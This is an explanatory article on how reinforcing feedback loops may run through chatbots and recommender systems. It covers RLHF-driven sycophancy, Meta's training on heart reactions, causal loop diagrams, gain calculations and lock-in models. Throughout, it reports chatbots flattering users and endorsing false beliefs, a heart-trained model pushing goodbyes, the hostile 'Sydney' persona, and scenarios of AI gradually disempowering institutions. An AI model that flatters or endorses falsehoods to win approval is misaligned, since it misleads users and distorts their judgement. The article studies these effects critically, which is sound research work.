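# Reinforcing feedback loops in AI-mediated information environments: how to find, interrupt and monitor them

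## Feedback loops and the AI systems that take part in them

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that leads back to its starting point. Such loops may run through the AI systems that now supply or select much of what people read. Chatbots write answers to questions, and recommender systems choose the posts, videos or articles that each person sees. For example, a user who has quarrelled with a sister might ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot agrees that the sister was in the wrong, and the user likes the answer and gives it a thumbs-up. The chatbot's company gathers many such ratings and trains the next version on them. That version agrees a little more readily with the next person who describes a quarrel, and that person likes the answer too.

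People worry about similar feedback loops between news feeds and political hostility, between AI answers and the websites that supply their facts, and between fake images and distrust of real ones. Showing that such a loop exists and grows is harder than drawing one, and takes some vocabulary and some knowledge of how AI systems learn.

### Links, loops, gain and delay

A link is one causal step, such as "more flattery leads to more trust". Several links in a row make a chain, which can do harm without being a loop. Feedback occurs when the output of a system returns as an input to one of its parts. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) take this definition from the mathematics of dynamical systems in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*.

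In a reinforcing loop, a change causes further change in the same direction. Money in a bank account earns interest, which increases the balance, so the account earns more interest. The same structure can also cause decline. Bare soil supports fewer plants, so fewer roots hold the soil and more of it washes away. Both examples come from *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), an essay by the systems analyst Donella Meadows that Nonprofit Quarterly later reprinted.

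In a balancing loop, a change causes a push in the opposite direction. When a room cools, the thermostat turns the furnace on until the room is warm again. A user also closes a balancing loop by discounting a chatbot's praise after noticing that it praises everything. Engineers call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative" without implying that either is good or bad. Other writers, as Pagan and colleagues point out, call any loop with a bad result "negative", so the same harmful reinforcing loop can be called positive in one paper and negative in another.

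Gain is the factor by which one pass round the loop multiplies a disturbance. If ten people with influenza infect twenty others, who infect forty, the gain is two and the outbreak grows. If ten infect five, who infect two or three, the gain is about a half and the outbreak dies out. Both outbreaks are reinforcing loops, because illness causes more illness, so finding a reinforcing loop is not enough to predict growth.

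Gain also changes as a loop runs. In an epidemic, it falls as fewer people are left to infect, and Meadows observes that some balancing loop usually sets in eventually. Saturation lowers gain too, as when a chatbot already agrees with nearly everything and has little room to agree more. Pagan and colleagues note that engineers rely on such limits when they build reinforcing loops into signal amplifiers.

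Delay is the time between a change and the return of its effect. Meadows once used a hotel shower in London whose water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, and she swung between scalding and freezing because she made each correction before the previous one had taken effect. Whether a delay is too long depends on how quickly the thing being controlled changes, so a minute is far too long for a shower but would hardly matter for a swimming pool.

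### How a recommender system learns from clicks

When someone opens a social media app that uses engagement ranking, the recommender system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model then uses the person's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to like, reply to or share each post. The system combines these estimates into one score per post, sorts the posts by score and shows those at the top. It records what the person does next and uses the records in the next round of training.

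The social network X published code for a system of this type in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system uses the same neural-network design as xAI's language model Grok-1 and ranks posts by predicted engagement, whereas older systems relied on hand-written rules. X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of the predicted reactions. If a reply counts for much more than a like, a post that will start an argument can outrank one that most readers would enjoy without replying.

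A recommender's output affects the behaviour data it later learns from. Users can click only on posts they have seen, so the system gathers evidence only about its own past choices. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a potentially endless cycle in which users' choices train the recommender and the recommender influences their next choices.

A feedback loop can change a user's record without changing the user's interests. Suppose a feed fills up with cooking videos and a user watches some of them because there is nothing else to watch. The user's record now resembles that of a cooking enthusiast, so the feed shows more cooking videos, although the user's interest in cooking has not changed. Pagan and colleagues distinguish this loop from one in which the videos change what the user cares about. A click log alone may look much the same in either case.

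Their simulations also show that such loops can end in very different ways. In one, about 1,000 users fell into two groups of nearly equal size, one of them more interested in a certain item. Users to whom the system did not recommend the item left the platform, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps the less interested group had shrunk from 504 people to 89, where it stayed. In another simulation the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and the loop removed the error because new clicks kept correcting the estimate. These toy models show that a loop can settle at a bad outcome, or correct a mistake, without growing without limit. They are not evidence about any real platform, and finding out whether actual feeds create filter bubbles or echo chambers requires field evidence.

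### How preference training works, and what sycophancy is

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then show it examples of good answers. Next, they use preference training to adjust the model so that it gives more of the answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The developers give the model a prompt, score its responses with a set of reward signals, and update the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal may reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, or whether users like it.

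Human rating is far too slow to score every answer in training, so developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The reward model then scores answers in place of the human raters. If the raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, the reward model gives such answers higher scores too.

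That weakness leads to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when this conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement, and measures it as the rate at which a model endorses the user's position on prompts where that position is false. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.) *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes affirming the user's actions and self-image. In its example, a user confesses to having done something wrong and the model replies that the action made perfect sense. The reply flatters the user by contradicting what they said, so a test that only counts agreement with stated beliefs would miss it.

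Training can visibly change a model's answers even when the bias is weak. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training gives more weight to the high-scoring answers among those the model could already give. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief in 30 answers out of 100 and corrects it in 70, and training doubles the weight of every endorsing answer. The endorsements then count as 60 against 70 corrections, so the model endorses the belief about 46% of the time. If the model had begun with one endorsement in 100, the same doubling would raise the rate only to about 2%. Training therefore has very little to amplify in a model that gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

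This process forms a feedback loop with the public only when a company trains on the reactions of its own users. Companies have often hired annotators who follow written guidelines instead, and then the pleased user from the opening example has no influence on the next version. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version) states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Business customers are opted out by default. Users who have opted out can still send feedback with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI attaches the whole conversation to it. Anthropic also stores the full conversation when a user presses either button, according to its *Is my data used for model training*.

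Meta deliberately built a feedback loop between users and a chatbot, and has documented nearly all of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji from users, an idea they borrowed from recommender systems. They then trained chatbots with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned live users to them. The version with the largest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, a rise from roughly 0.10% to 0.13% of replies.

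Users tend to give hearts when they close a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. After training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye to people who did not want to leave. Han and colleagues report that the main change was a more cheerful tone. They did not measure agreement with false beliefs, so the experiment is evidence about approval in general and only suggestive about sycophancy.

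### Seconds, weeks and versions

The shortest loop runs inside a single conversation. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. Shapira and colleagues treat the whole dialogue as the input because a user may reveal a belief gradually. If the third reply endorses a suspicion about a colleague, the user may state the suspicion more firmly in the fourth message, and the model's next reply may match that firmer view. This loop requires no retraining. If the chatbot has no memory of past chats, a new conversation starts the process from zero.

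Over weeks, effects carry over from one conversation to the next through the user's habits or trust, and through the software's memory feature if it has one. OpenAI reported that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. At Meta, people whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but the result is still a correlation, and people who give hearts may simply be those who like chatbots.

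The slowest loops run through successive versions of a model and through institutions. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, so each pass through training took months. It takes years for a newspaper to lose readers to AI summaries and then close its science desk.

Firms can go wrong when they use short-term feedback to guide a process that unfolds slowly. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Researchers face a similar problem. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can detect a feedback loop within a conversation, but not one that runs through training, because the model does not change during the experiment.

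### Three claims that need separate proof

Anyone who calls flattery and trust a vicious circle makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that one affects the other, that the effects form a loop, and that the loop's gain exceeds 1.

A well-run experiment can establish a link in a feedback loop. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants were assigned to the chatbots at random, so the flattery caused the difference. Cheng and colleagues also argue that users' approval can feed back into training and produce more flattery. This is plausible, and Meta's experiment makes it more so, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it.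 They also did not track whether people came back to the chatbot.

Showing that a feedback loop exists requires evidence for each link and evidence that the links connect. This is hard because the people who trust a flattering chatbot in an experiment may not be the people whose ratings reach the training data. Heart reactions at Meta were rare, and Han and colleagues found them clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A finding about advice on family quarrels and a finding about hearts in companionship chats may therefore not be part of the same loop.

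The claim about gain is the one that justifies alarm, and it has the least evidence. For the gain to exceed 1, an initial rise in flattery would have to cause a larger one despite everything that counteracts it, including the reward for correct answers, the staff who test new versions, and the users who grow tired of praise. Meta's 28% is not a gain in this sense, because the push came from a weight that engineers chose rather than from an earlier rise in hearts. Han and colleagues report only a single pass through the loop. A loop with a gain below 1 stops by itself, but it can still do damage because it makes the original problem larger than it would otherwise have been.

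Many published accounts of reinforcing feedback loops establish only that a link exists. Pedreschi and colleagues reviewed the research on recommender systems and found only a handful of studies that examine the feedback loop itself. Data sets usually record what users chose at one moment but not the recommendations that shaped the choice, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and calls for researchers to measure outcomes each time a system is retrained. They would need a record, for each round, of what the system showed, how people reacted, and how those reactions entered the next round of training. Platforms hold most of this data and rarely publish it.

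## Mapping a suspected loop link by link

A causal loop diagram shows a set of quantities, with an arrow for each link between them. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. The diagram breaks a general worry into separate claims that someone can check.

### From a worry to a diagram

Suppose the teachers at a university worry that students are becoming dependent on AI. "Dependence" is too vague for a diagram, because two researchers could measure it differently and get opposite results. Better quantities would be the share of assignments a student drafts with a chatbot, the hours they spend writing without one, and their marks in supervised exams. The Systems Thinker's *Guidelines for Drawing Causal Loop Diagrams* recommends a time horizon long enough for the effects to play out, which here means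 several years. It adds that a quantity can probably be left out if doubling or halving it would hardly affect the problem.

The next step is to draw the arrows and give each one a sign. More drafting with a chatbot leaves fewer hours of unaided writing (minus). More unaided writing raises exam marks (plus). Higher marks make the student less inclined to use the chatbot (minus). An even number of minus signs makes a loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing. But people easily mislabel or miscount signs, so Sterman (2001), in *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part I*, recommends tracing a small change around the loop instead. Here chatbot use rises, practice falls, marks fall and chatbot use rises again, so the loop is reinforcing.

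Some arrows seem to need both a plus and a minus sign. Sterman, who teaches at MIT, gives the example of price and revenue. A higher price brings in more money per sale but usually reduces the number of sales, so the diagram should show two paths. Similarly, a chatbot that writes a student's essay reduces practice, while one that questions the student about a draft may increase it, so the diagram needs to show the two kinds of use as separate quantities.

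Each arrow should also be labelled with the person or organisation whose behaviour produces the effect, and with a rough delay. The student decides whether to open the chatbot, the developer decides whether it will write a whole essay, and the university decides how much supervised writing to require. Students might practise less within a week but take a year to lose skill, so a one-term study could find the first effect and miss the second.

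### Grading the evidence for each link

Experts can agree on a causal map and still need to change it after checking the literature. Uleman, Luijten and colleagues (2024), in *Triangulation for causal loop diagrams*, mapped how depressive symptoms develop in healthy adults under stress. Four experts agreed unanimously on 33 links between 14 quantities. They then searched the literature and found no support for four of the links. They dropped two, kept the other two with the label "hypothetical", and reversed the direction of another link.

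Finally, they used an algorithm to look for causal links in data from about 400 people, whom the underlying study had assessed up to three times in a year. It found 12 links, seven of which the experts had not drawn. The final map had 36 links. During the process, a reinforcing loop between stress and inflammation disappeared, and a new one appeared between body mass index and perceived social support. The algorithm was also fallible. When the team reran it on the 51 people with complete data, it found 11 links, only six of which matched the earlier result.

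A literature search may not establish which way a link runs. *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients’ Demand*, a study of why patients ask for care of little value, found that most earlier research reported associations without examining their direction or sign. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) argues that system dynamics modellers have put too little effort into investigating causality. A map should therefore record whether the evidence for each link is an experiment with people, a correlation, a simulation, or only an argument.

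### Five suspected loops

The table maps five commonly suspected loops. The delays are rough guesses. Where the last column lists a type of record or trial, researchers could use it to test the link.

| Loop | Link | Sign | Who acts | Likely delay | Evidence, or a way to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Flattery → approval | + | Users | Seconds | Experiment |
| Training | Approval → reward for flattery | + | Developers | Weeks to months | Meta's experiment, for heart reactions |
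| Training | Reward for flattery → flattery | + | Developers | Months | Mathematical model; experiment on cheerful tone |
| Conversation | User's confidence → endorsement | + | Chatbot | Seconds | Simulation |
| Conversation | Endorsement → user's confidence | + | User | Minutes | Experiment |
| Skill | AI answers used → unaided practice | − | Students, workers | Days | Students' own accounts |
| Skill | Unaided practice → skill | + | Students, workers | Months to years | Research on learning |
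| Skill | Skill → AI answers used | − | Students, workers | Weeks | Correlation, for confidence rather than skill |
| Knowledge | AI answers used → visits to open sites | − | Readers | Days | Traffic records |
| Knowledge | Visits → new contributions | + | Contributors | Months | Edit histories |
| Knowledge | New contributions → AI answers used (open sites become more useful) | − | Readers | Years | Comparison between topics |
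| Knowledge | New contributions → AI answers used (AI answers improve) | + | Developers, readers | Months to years | Comparison between topics |
| Trust | Distrust of news → AI answers used | + | Readers | Weeks | Repeated surveys of the same people |
| Trust | AI answers used → direct reading of news | − | Readers | Weeks | Browsing records |
| Trust | Direct reading of news → distrust of news | − | Readers | Months to years | Trials that assign people news to read |

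**Training.** In this loop, users reward flattery and developers train on the reward. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could go wrong even if nobody wants a flattering chatbot. A thumbs-up only crudely measures what people value in an answer, including accuracy and long-term benefit, so training on it can move the model away from those things, much as counting citations can distort academic work.

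**Conversation.** Dohnány and colleagues focus mainly on the loop within a chat between a user's belief and the chatbot's replies, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. To test this, they ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Each began with the employee wondering why the team had not invited them to lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Higher paranoia in either speaker's message predicted higher paranoia in the other's next message.

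The simulation shows that one language model can draw another into a suspicion, but it had no human users. The researchers had told both copies what sort of character to play, and had designed some of the chatbot characters to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supplies some of the missing human evidence, reporting that answers tailored to people's hypotheses made them more confident but no closer to the truth. That supports the link from endorsement to confidence, but the rest of the loop is the paper's inference.

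A similar but slower loop runs between a person and an assistant that learns the person's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models it with equations. The assistant updates its picture of the user's values as they change, while its influence pulls those values back towards that picture. The probability that the user relies on the assistant is exp(−γd²), where *d* is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, and γ is the user's sensitivity to a mismatch. The formula does not account for how well either fits the outside world, so the user keeps relying on the assistant if both fall out of date together, which the paper calls a trust trap.

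The model also includes sycophancy, which hides part of the mismatch from the user. The exponent becomes −γ(1−*s*)d², where *s* is 0 if the assistant hides none of the mismatch and approaches 1 if it hides almost all of it. With the default γ of 5 and a distance of 0.5, the probability of use is 29% when *s* is 0 and 78% when *s* is 0.8.

The model contains no data from users, and its trap depends on the absence of two causal links. Users never abandon the assistant because of bad results from its advice, so the model lacks an obvious balancing loop. Heavier use also does not increase the assistant's influence. Tomašev and colleagues consider that link but hold influence constant in the version they analyse. Use therefore stays high because nothing in the model reduces it, not because trust and use reinforce each other. The assistant does make users slower to adapt. At the default settings,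 a user whose surroundings change steadily ends up 40 time steps behind them, compared with 20 for a user the assistant does not influence.

**Skill.** *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a self-reinforcing harm cycle in education. Students who hand their thinking to AI make less effort, trust its answers too much, lose confidence in their own judgement and then depend on it more. In 39 of the 49 essays the team analysed, students at three Swiss schools linked reliance on AI to reduced thinking. This is evidence of what students believe, since nobody measured their thinking. The paper also cites large studies in which heavy reliance on AI goes with lower critical thinking scores, but this may be because weaker students turn to AI more often. In the paper's diagram, the arrow that closes the cycle is dashed to show that the evidence for it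 is weak.

Employers could start a similar loop before AI can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task will invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. A map of this loop would need to show expected AI ability separately from actual ability.

**Knowledge.** Readers who get answers from a chatbot have less reason to visit Wikipedia or a question-and-answer site, and a site with fewer visitors may attract fewer contributors. If these sites get worse as a result, more readers might turn to AI, which would make the loop reinforcing. But chatbots also draw on these sites, so their answers might get worse too and drive readers away, which would make the loop balancing. The table therefore gives each path its own row.

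AI output can enter the public knowledge pool as well. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and later models were trained on the text. A short prompt can now produce a Sydney-like persona in models from other companies. This is a single anecdote, and it includes a balancing response, because companies usually adjust their public models to prevent the persona from appearing.

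**Trust.** *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that synthetic media can erode trust in institutions. Synthetic media would then be an outside cause of distrust, but that alone would not close the trust loop. The loop closes only if people who distrust the news ask a chatbot instead, read less news themselves, and so have fewer chances to discover that a report was right. These steps are all plausible, but the paper's argument does not establish them.

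### Links between the loops

Separate harms reinforce one another only if a chain of links leads from one to another and back. The skill, knowledge and trust loops are connected this way because all three include the number of AI answers people use. A student who loses the habit of research asks a chatbot more often and visits fewer open sites. If those sites then decline, the chatbot becomes the easiest option, and the student practises research even less.

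The map needs other cross-links too:

- Training that increases flattery also increases endorsement in conversations, and users whose beliefs the chatbot has endorsed may give it more approval.
- People with less practice at checking claims may gain more confidence from the same endorsement.
- A firmer false belief may make someone distrust the news outlets that contradict it.
- People with less knowledge of a subject have less to contribute to open sites.

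All four are conjectures. Dohnány, Tomašev and Favero each worked on one loop with colleagues, and none measured how strongly that loop affects the others.

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of links between whole institutions. They argue that AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that a loss in one can cause losses in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend the money on lobbying and publicity to obtain friendlier rules, which then increase their profits. A remedy in one area can also shift the problem to another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they rely on a state that no longer needs their taxes, so they lose political leverage.

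Their evidence is argument and historical comparison. The tobacco industry used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes, and governments that rely on oil revenue have tended to be less accountable to their citizens. These cases show that such links can occur, but not how strong they are for AI.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the same incentives push each institution towards AI independently. Such a shared cause could make the economy, culture and politics worsen at the same time even if none of them affected the others, so harms that rise together are not enough to show that they reinforce one another.

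### Looking for balancing loops

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback and treat the public as passive. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and resist pressure on their freedom, citing the Hollywood writers who bargained for limits on AI in 2023 and attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data.

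The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, elections and protest, and argue that AI will weaken them. The disagreement is about how strong these forces will be and how soon they will act. Jedlička relies mainly on historical precedents such as the Luddites, and accepts that the direct impact of their machine-breaking was often short-lived.

According to Sterman, every balancing loop has a goal, which the diagram should show. In the loop driven by annoyance with flattery, the goal is honest advice and the user acts to get it. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), 12 participants worried that AI told them what they wanted to hear, and some thought users could correct this by asking it to disagree. Another participant described a reinforcing loop in which isolation leads people to use AI more, which deepens their isolation. The interviews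 do not show whether worried users cut back on using AI.

Flattery also annoys users only when they notice it. The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams—Part II* recommends drawing actual and perceived conditions as separate quantities, and actual and perceived flattery may differ widely. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which users typically underestimated how sycophantic chatbots are.

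Users can learn from bad outcomes, but at very different speeds. Someone who misses a train because of a chatbot's mistake learns within the hour, while someone who follows bad advice about a marriage may never know what better advice would have done. Fact-checkers can correct viral posts but don't see private chats. Competition needs two arrows on the map, because a rival can win customers with more accurate answers or with more pleasing ones. Developers can also act directly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

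### Common mapping errors

A vague term can make a diagram show a loop that does not exist. Suppose one study finds that flattery increases "trust in AI", and another finds that "trust in AI" reduces fact-checking. Trust may mean a high rating after a chat in the first study and acting on medical advice without a second opinion in the second. The diagram would then connect the two findings only because they share a label.

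People mapping a loop also draw links between things that only share a cause. Sterman's example is that ice-cream sales and murders both rise in hot weather, so banning ice cream would not prevent murders. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies in which heavy chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness. Chatbots may have caused some of the loneliness, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. If so, cutting chatbot use would not end the loneliness.

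Another error is to measure one link and assume the rest. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found them much more sycophantic towards users with an inflated view of themselves than towards users with unethical proposals (average scores of 3.27 and 1.72). It then states that self-reinforcing cycles follow, as users return for more praise and become surer of themselves. But the scores measure the models' answers, not whether users came back. The paper also leaves out possible balancing loops, such as users getting bored with the praise or hearing from friends that they are wrong.

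## Calculating whether a loop grows or dies out

A causal map shows the direction of each link's effect. Predicting growth also requires estimating each link's strength, because the gain of a loop is the product of its link strengths. Suppose 10 extra points of flattery raise users' approval by 5 points, those 5 points raise the reward for flattery by 4, and those 4 lead to 6 extra points of flattery in the next version. The strengths are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, so the gain is 0.6 and the rise shrinks with every pass. The numbers in this and the other worked examples below are illustrative.

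### One loop and one shock

The simplest model of a loop is a single equation:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + shock

Here x is how far a quantity is above its usual level, t is the number of passes around the loop, and g is the gain. The table shows the excess that remains after a faulty update adds 10 points of flattery once and nothing else disturbs the system.

| Passes | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 1.1 | Gain falls from 1.1 towards 1 as x nears 100 |
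|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 25.9 | 22.6 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 1,174 | 94.4 |

With a gain of 0.5 the shock fades quickly, but the loop still doubles the total harm, since 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 20. In general, the total is the shock divided by 1 − g, where g is the gain. A gain of 0.9 multiplies the harm by ten and a gain of 0.95 by twenty, so a small error in measuring a gain near 1 causes a large error in the estimated harm.

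Balancing loops count as negative terms in the same sum. If a reinforcing loop returns 1.1 times a disturbance and annoyed users counteract 0.3 times the disturbance in the same period, the net gain is 0.8 and the disturbance fades.

No real quantity can grow as the middle column does for long, so the last column includes saturation. Its growth factor falls as x rises, reaching 1.05 when x is 50 and exactly 1 when x is 100. The two growing columns are similar for the first ten passes but differ by a factor of twelve after fifty.

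Measuring a loop after it has saturated can be misleading. Once x has settled at 100, a small change to x shrinks by about a tenth with each pass, so an experiment would find a gain of 0.9. That would be correct for small changes near the ceiling, but it would not show that the loop was harmless while x was growing.

*Learning Whom to Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model of credibility in social learning with a similar threshold. The gain near an undecided starting point is the product of three strengths, and disturbances fade if it is below 1. If it is above 1, the group leaves the undecided state, but its position stays within fixed limits. Crossing the threshold does not by itself prove that the group will become polarised or agree on something false.

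### Two loops that feed each other

Suppose researchers track two quantities, dependence on chatbots and distrust of other sources. Each month, each quantity carries over 0.8 of its own excess and adds 0.3 of that excess to the other:

- dependence next month = 0.8 × dependence + 0.3 × distrust
- distrust next month = 0.3 × dependence + 0.8 × distrust

Without the cross-links, the excess in dependence and the excess in distrust would both shrink by a fifth every month, but with them the combined excess grows. If dependence starts 10 points above its usual level and distrust starts at its usual level, they are 8 and 3 points above their usual levels after one month, and 7.3 and 4.8 points above after two. The total excess rises from 10 to 11 to 12.1 points.

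Dependence falls for the first three months and does not pass its starting level until the eighth month. Researchers who ran a three-month study and ignored distrust would conclude that dependence was fading.

The growth factor of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix formed by the four numbers in the equations. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a fixed mix of the quantities grows or shrinks each period. Here, an equal mix of dependence and distrust is multiplied by 1.1 each month, while any difference between them halves. The mix with the larger factor comes to dominate whatever the starting values, so the pair grows if the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

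The gain per pass leads to the same conclusion. A point of dependence shrinks by a fifth each month, so it lasts five months on average. It adds 0.3 points of distrust per month, or 1.5 points in total. A point of distrust likewise adds 1.5 points of dependence, so one pass round the loop multiplies a disturbance by 2.25. In a system like this, the gain per pass and the growth factor per month always fall on the same side of 1.

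Suppose there is money for only one intervention. Lowering one cross-link from 0.3 to 0.1, so that dependence breeds less distrust, reduces the monthly factor to 0.97 and stops the growth. Lowering one self-link by the same 0.2, so that dependence wears off faster, reduces the factor only to 1.02, so dependence and distrust keep growing. The first cut works better because it removes two-thirds of the distrust that each point of dependence causes over time, while the second removes half.

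The comparison is a little unfair, because 0.2 is two-thirds of a cross-link but only a quarter of a self-link. Reducing a self-link to below 0.55 would also stop the growth. In practice, it matters how far someone can move each link, and the calculation shows how far a link must move to stop the growth.

In other systems a self-link may be decisive. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) models public trust together with disruptive events that can set off further events. In its simulations, the system becomes unstable because events trigger one another strongly enough, not because the level of trust changes, so a campaign to raise trust would be the wrong remedy there.

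### Errors that pass between people and AI

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, apply the two-quantity calculation to false information. They track the average error in people's beliefs and the error in an AI system's output. People pass errors to one another and take in more from the AI, which then retrains partly on what people believe. Errors die out when

α(1−δ)(1−μ) + (1−δ)μ(1−κ) < 1

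In this condition, α is how much resharing and ranking amplify errors, δ is the share of errors that people drop through checking or forgetting, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and κ is the share of AI error that a regulator filters out. The left-hand term covers errors people get from one another, and the right-hand term covers errors they get from AI. Bos and Bosi compare the largest eigenvalue to the basic reproduction number of an epidemic.

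Whether the loop grows does not depend on how much weight retraining gives to new data. If people's errors would fade without the AI, giving more weight to old data can slow the growth but cannot stop it.

If α(1−δ) is below 1, meaning that errors die out without AI, the left side of Bos and Bosi's condition stays below 1 however much people use AI, even with no filter. The condition therefore does not support their conclusion that a society that would be stable without AI needs stronger filtering as it relies on AI more.

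Filtering matters only where errors would spread even without AI, and in those cases getting more information from AI reduces the need for filtering. Suppose α is 2 and δ is 0.3. Without AI, the left side is 1.4. If people get half of their information from AI, it falls to 1.05, and the filter must remove about 14% of the AI's error. At 60%, it is 0.98, which is below 1, so no filter is necessary.

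This happens because resharing multiplies the errors people get from one another but not the errors they get directly from AI, so errors are amplified less when AI replaces other people as a source. A version of the model in which AI also amplified errors might restore the warning, but the published equations do not establish this.

### The lock-in model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) uses a similar threshold to argue that people and a chatbot can lead each other into a firm false belief. In its model, *N* agents estimate an unknown number. At each step, every agent takes a measurement that is noisy but right on average.

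In the model, each agent has a private belief, which is the average of its own measurements. Its confidence, defined as precision (1 divided by the variance), rises by the same amount with every measurement. The agent also has a combined belief, which mixes the private one with what it hears from others and gives more weight to confident speakers. Other agents see only the combined belief, so they cannot tell how much of it comes from the agent's own measurements.

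A trust matrix, **W**, records how much each agent trusts every other. An entry of 0 means that the agent ignores the other, 1 means that it counts the other's confidence in full, and 0.1 means that it counts a tenth. Confidence then changes as follows:

confidence at the next step = confidence from own measurements + **W** × everyone's current confidence

For a chatbot, the group consists of one AI and *N* − 1 users who do not talk to one another. The AI gives each user's belief a trust weight of λ1, which represents the strength of preference learning. Each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ2.

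The problem is double counting. A user's belief reaches the AI, which blends it with other users' beliefs and returns the blend. The user treats this as independent evidence and becomes more confident, although it partly reflects the user's own opinion. The AI then learns from the more confident user.

In one pass, the AI multiplies each user's confidence by λ1 and adds the results, then each user multiplies the total by λ2. The gain is therefore (*N*−1)λ1λ2, and lock-in occurs when it exceeds 1.

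With *N* = 101 and both trust weights at 0.12, the gain is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44. Each pass takes two steps, so confidence grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, which is the largest eigenvalue of the trust matrix. After ten passes, the echoed confidence has grown 38-fold, while confidence from real measurements has grown only in proportion to time. New measurements soon have almost no effect on the belief, which stays close to where the earliest ones put it. Halving either trust weight reduces the gain to 0.72, and the group then approaches the truth.

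Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three gains. At a gain of 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0, it still tended towards the truth but with too much confidence, and at 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

The proof shows that the group has no chance of ending exactly at the truth, but the "false" belief it locks in may be only slightly wrong. If 100 users make independent errors at the start, the errors partly cancel and the locked-in belief could be nearly right, though a bias that all the users share would not cancel. The theorem as printed also refers to the private average, which always approaches the truth as measurements accumulate, while the proof is about the combined belief.

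### A simulation with 100 language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated beliefs expressed in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority received the group's opinions and stated one of its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs in fewer than ten words. Another model, GPT-4.1, placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

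Opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. The agents began in two camps on whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, but their opinions were tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

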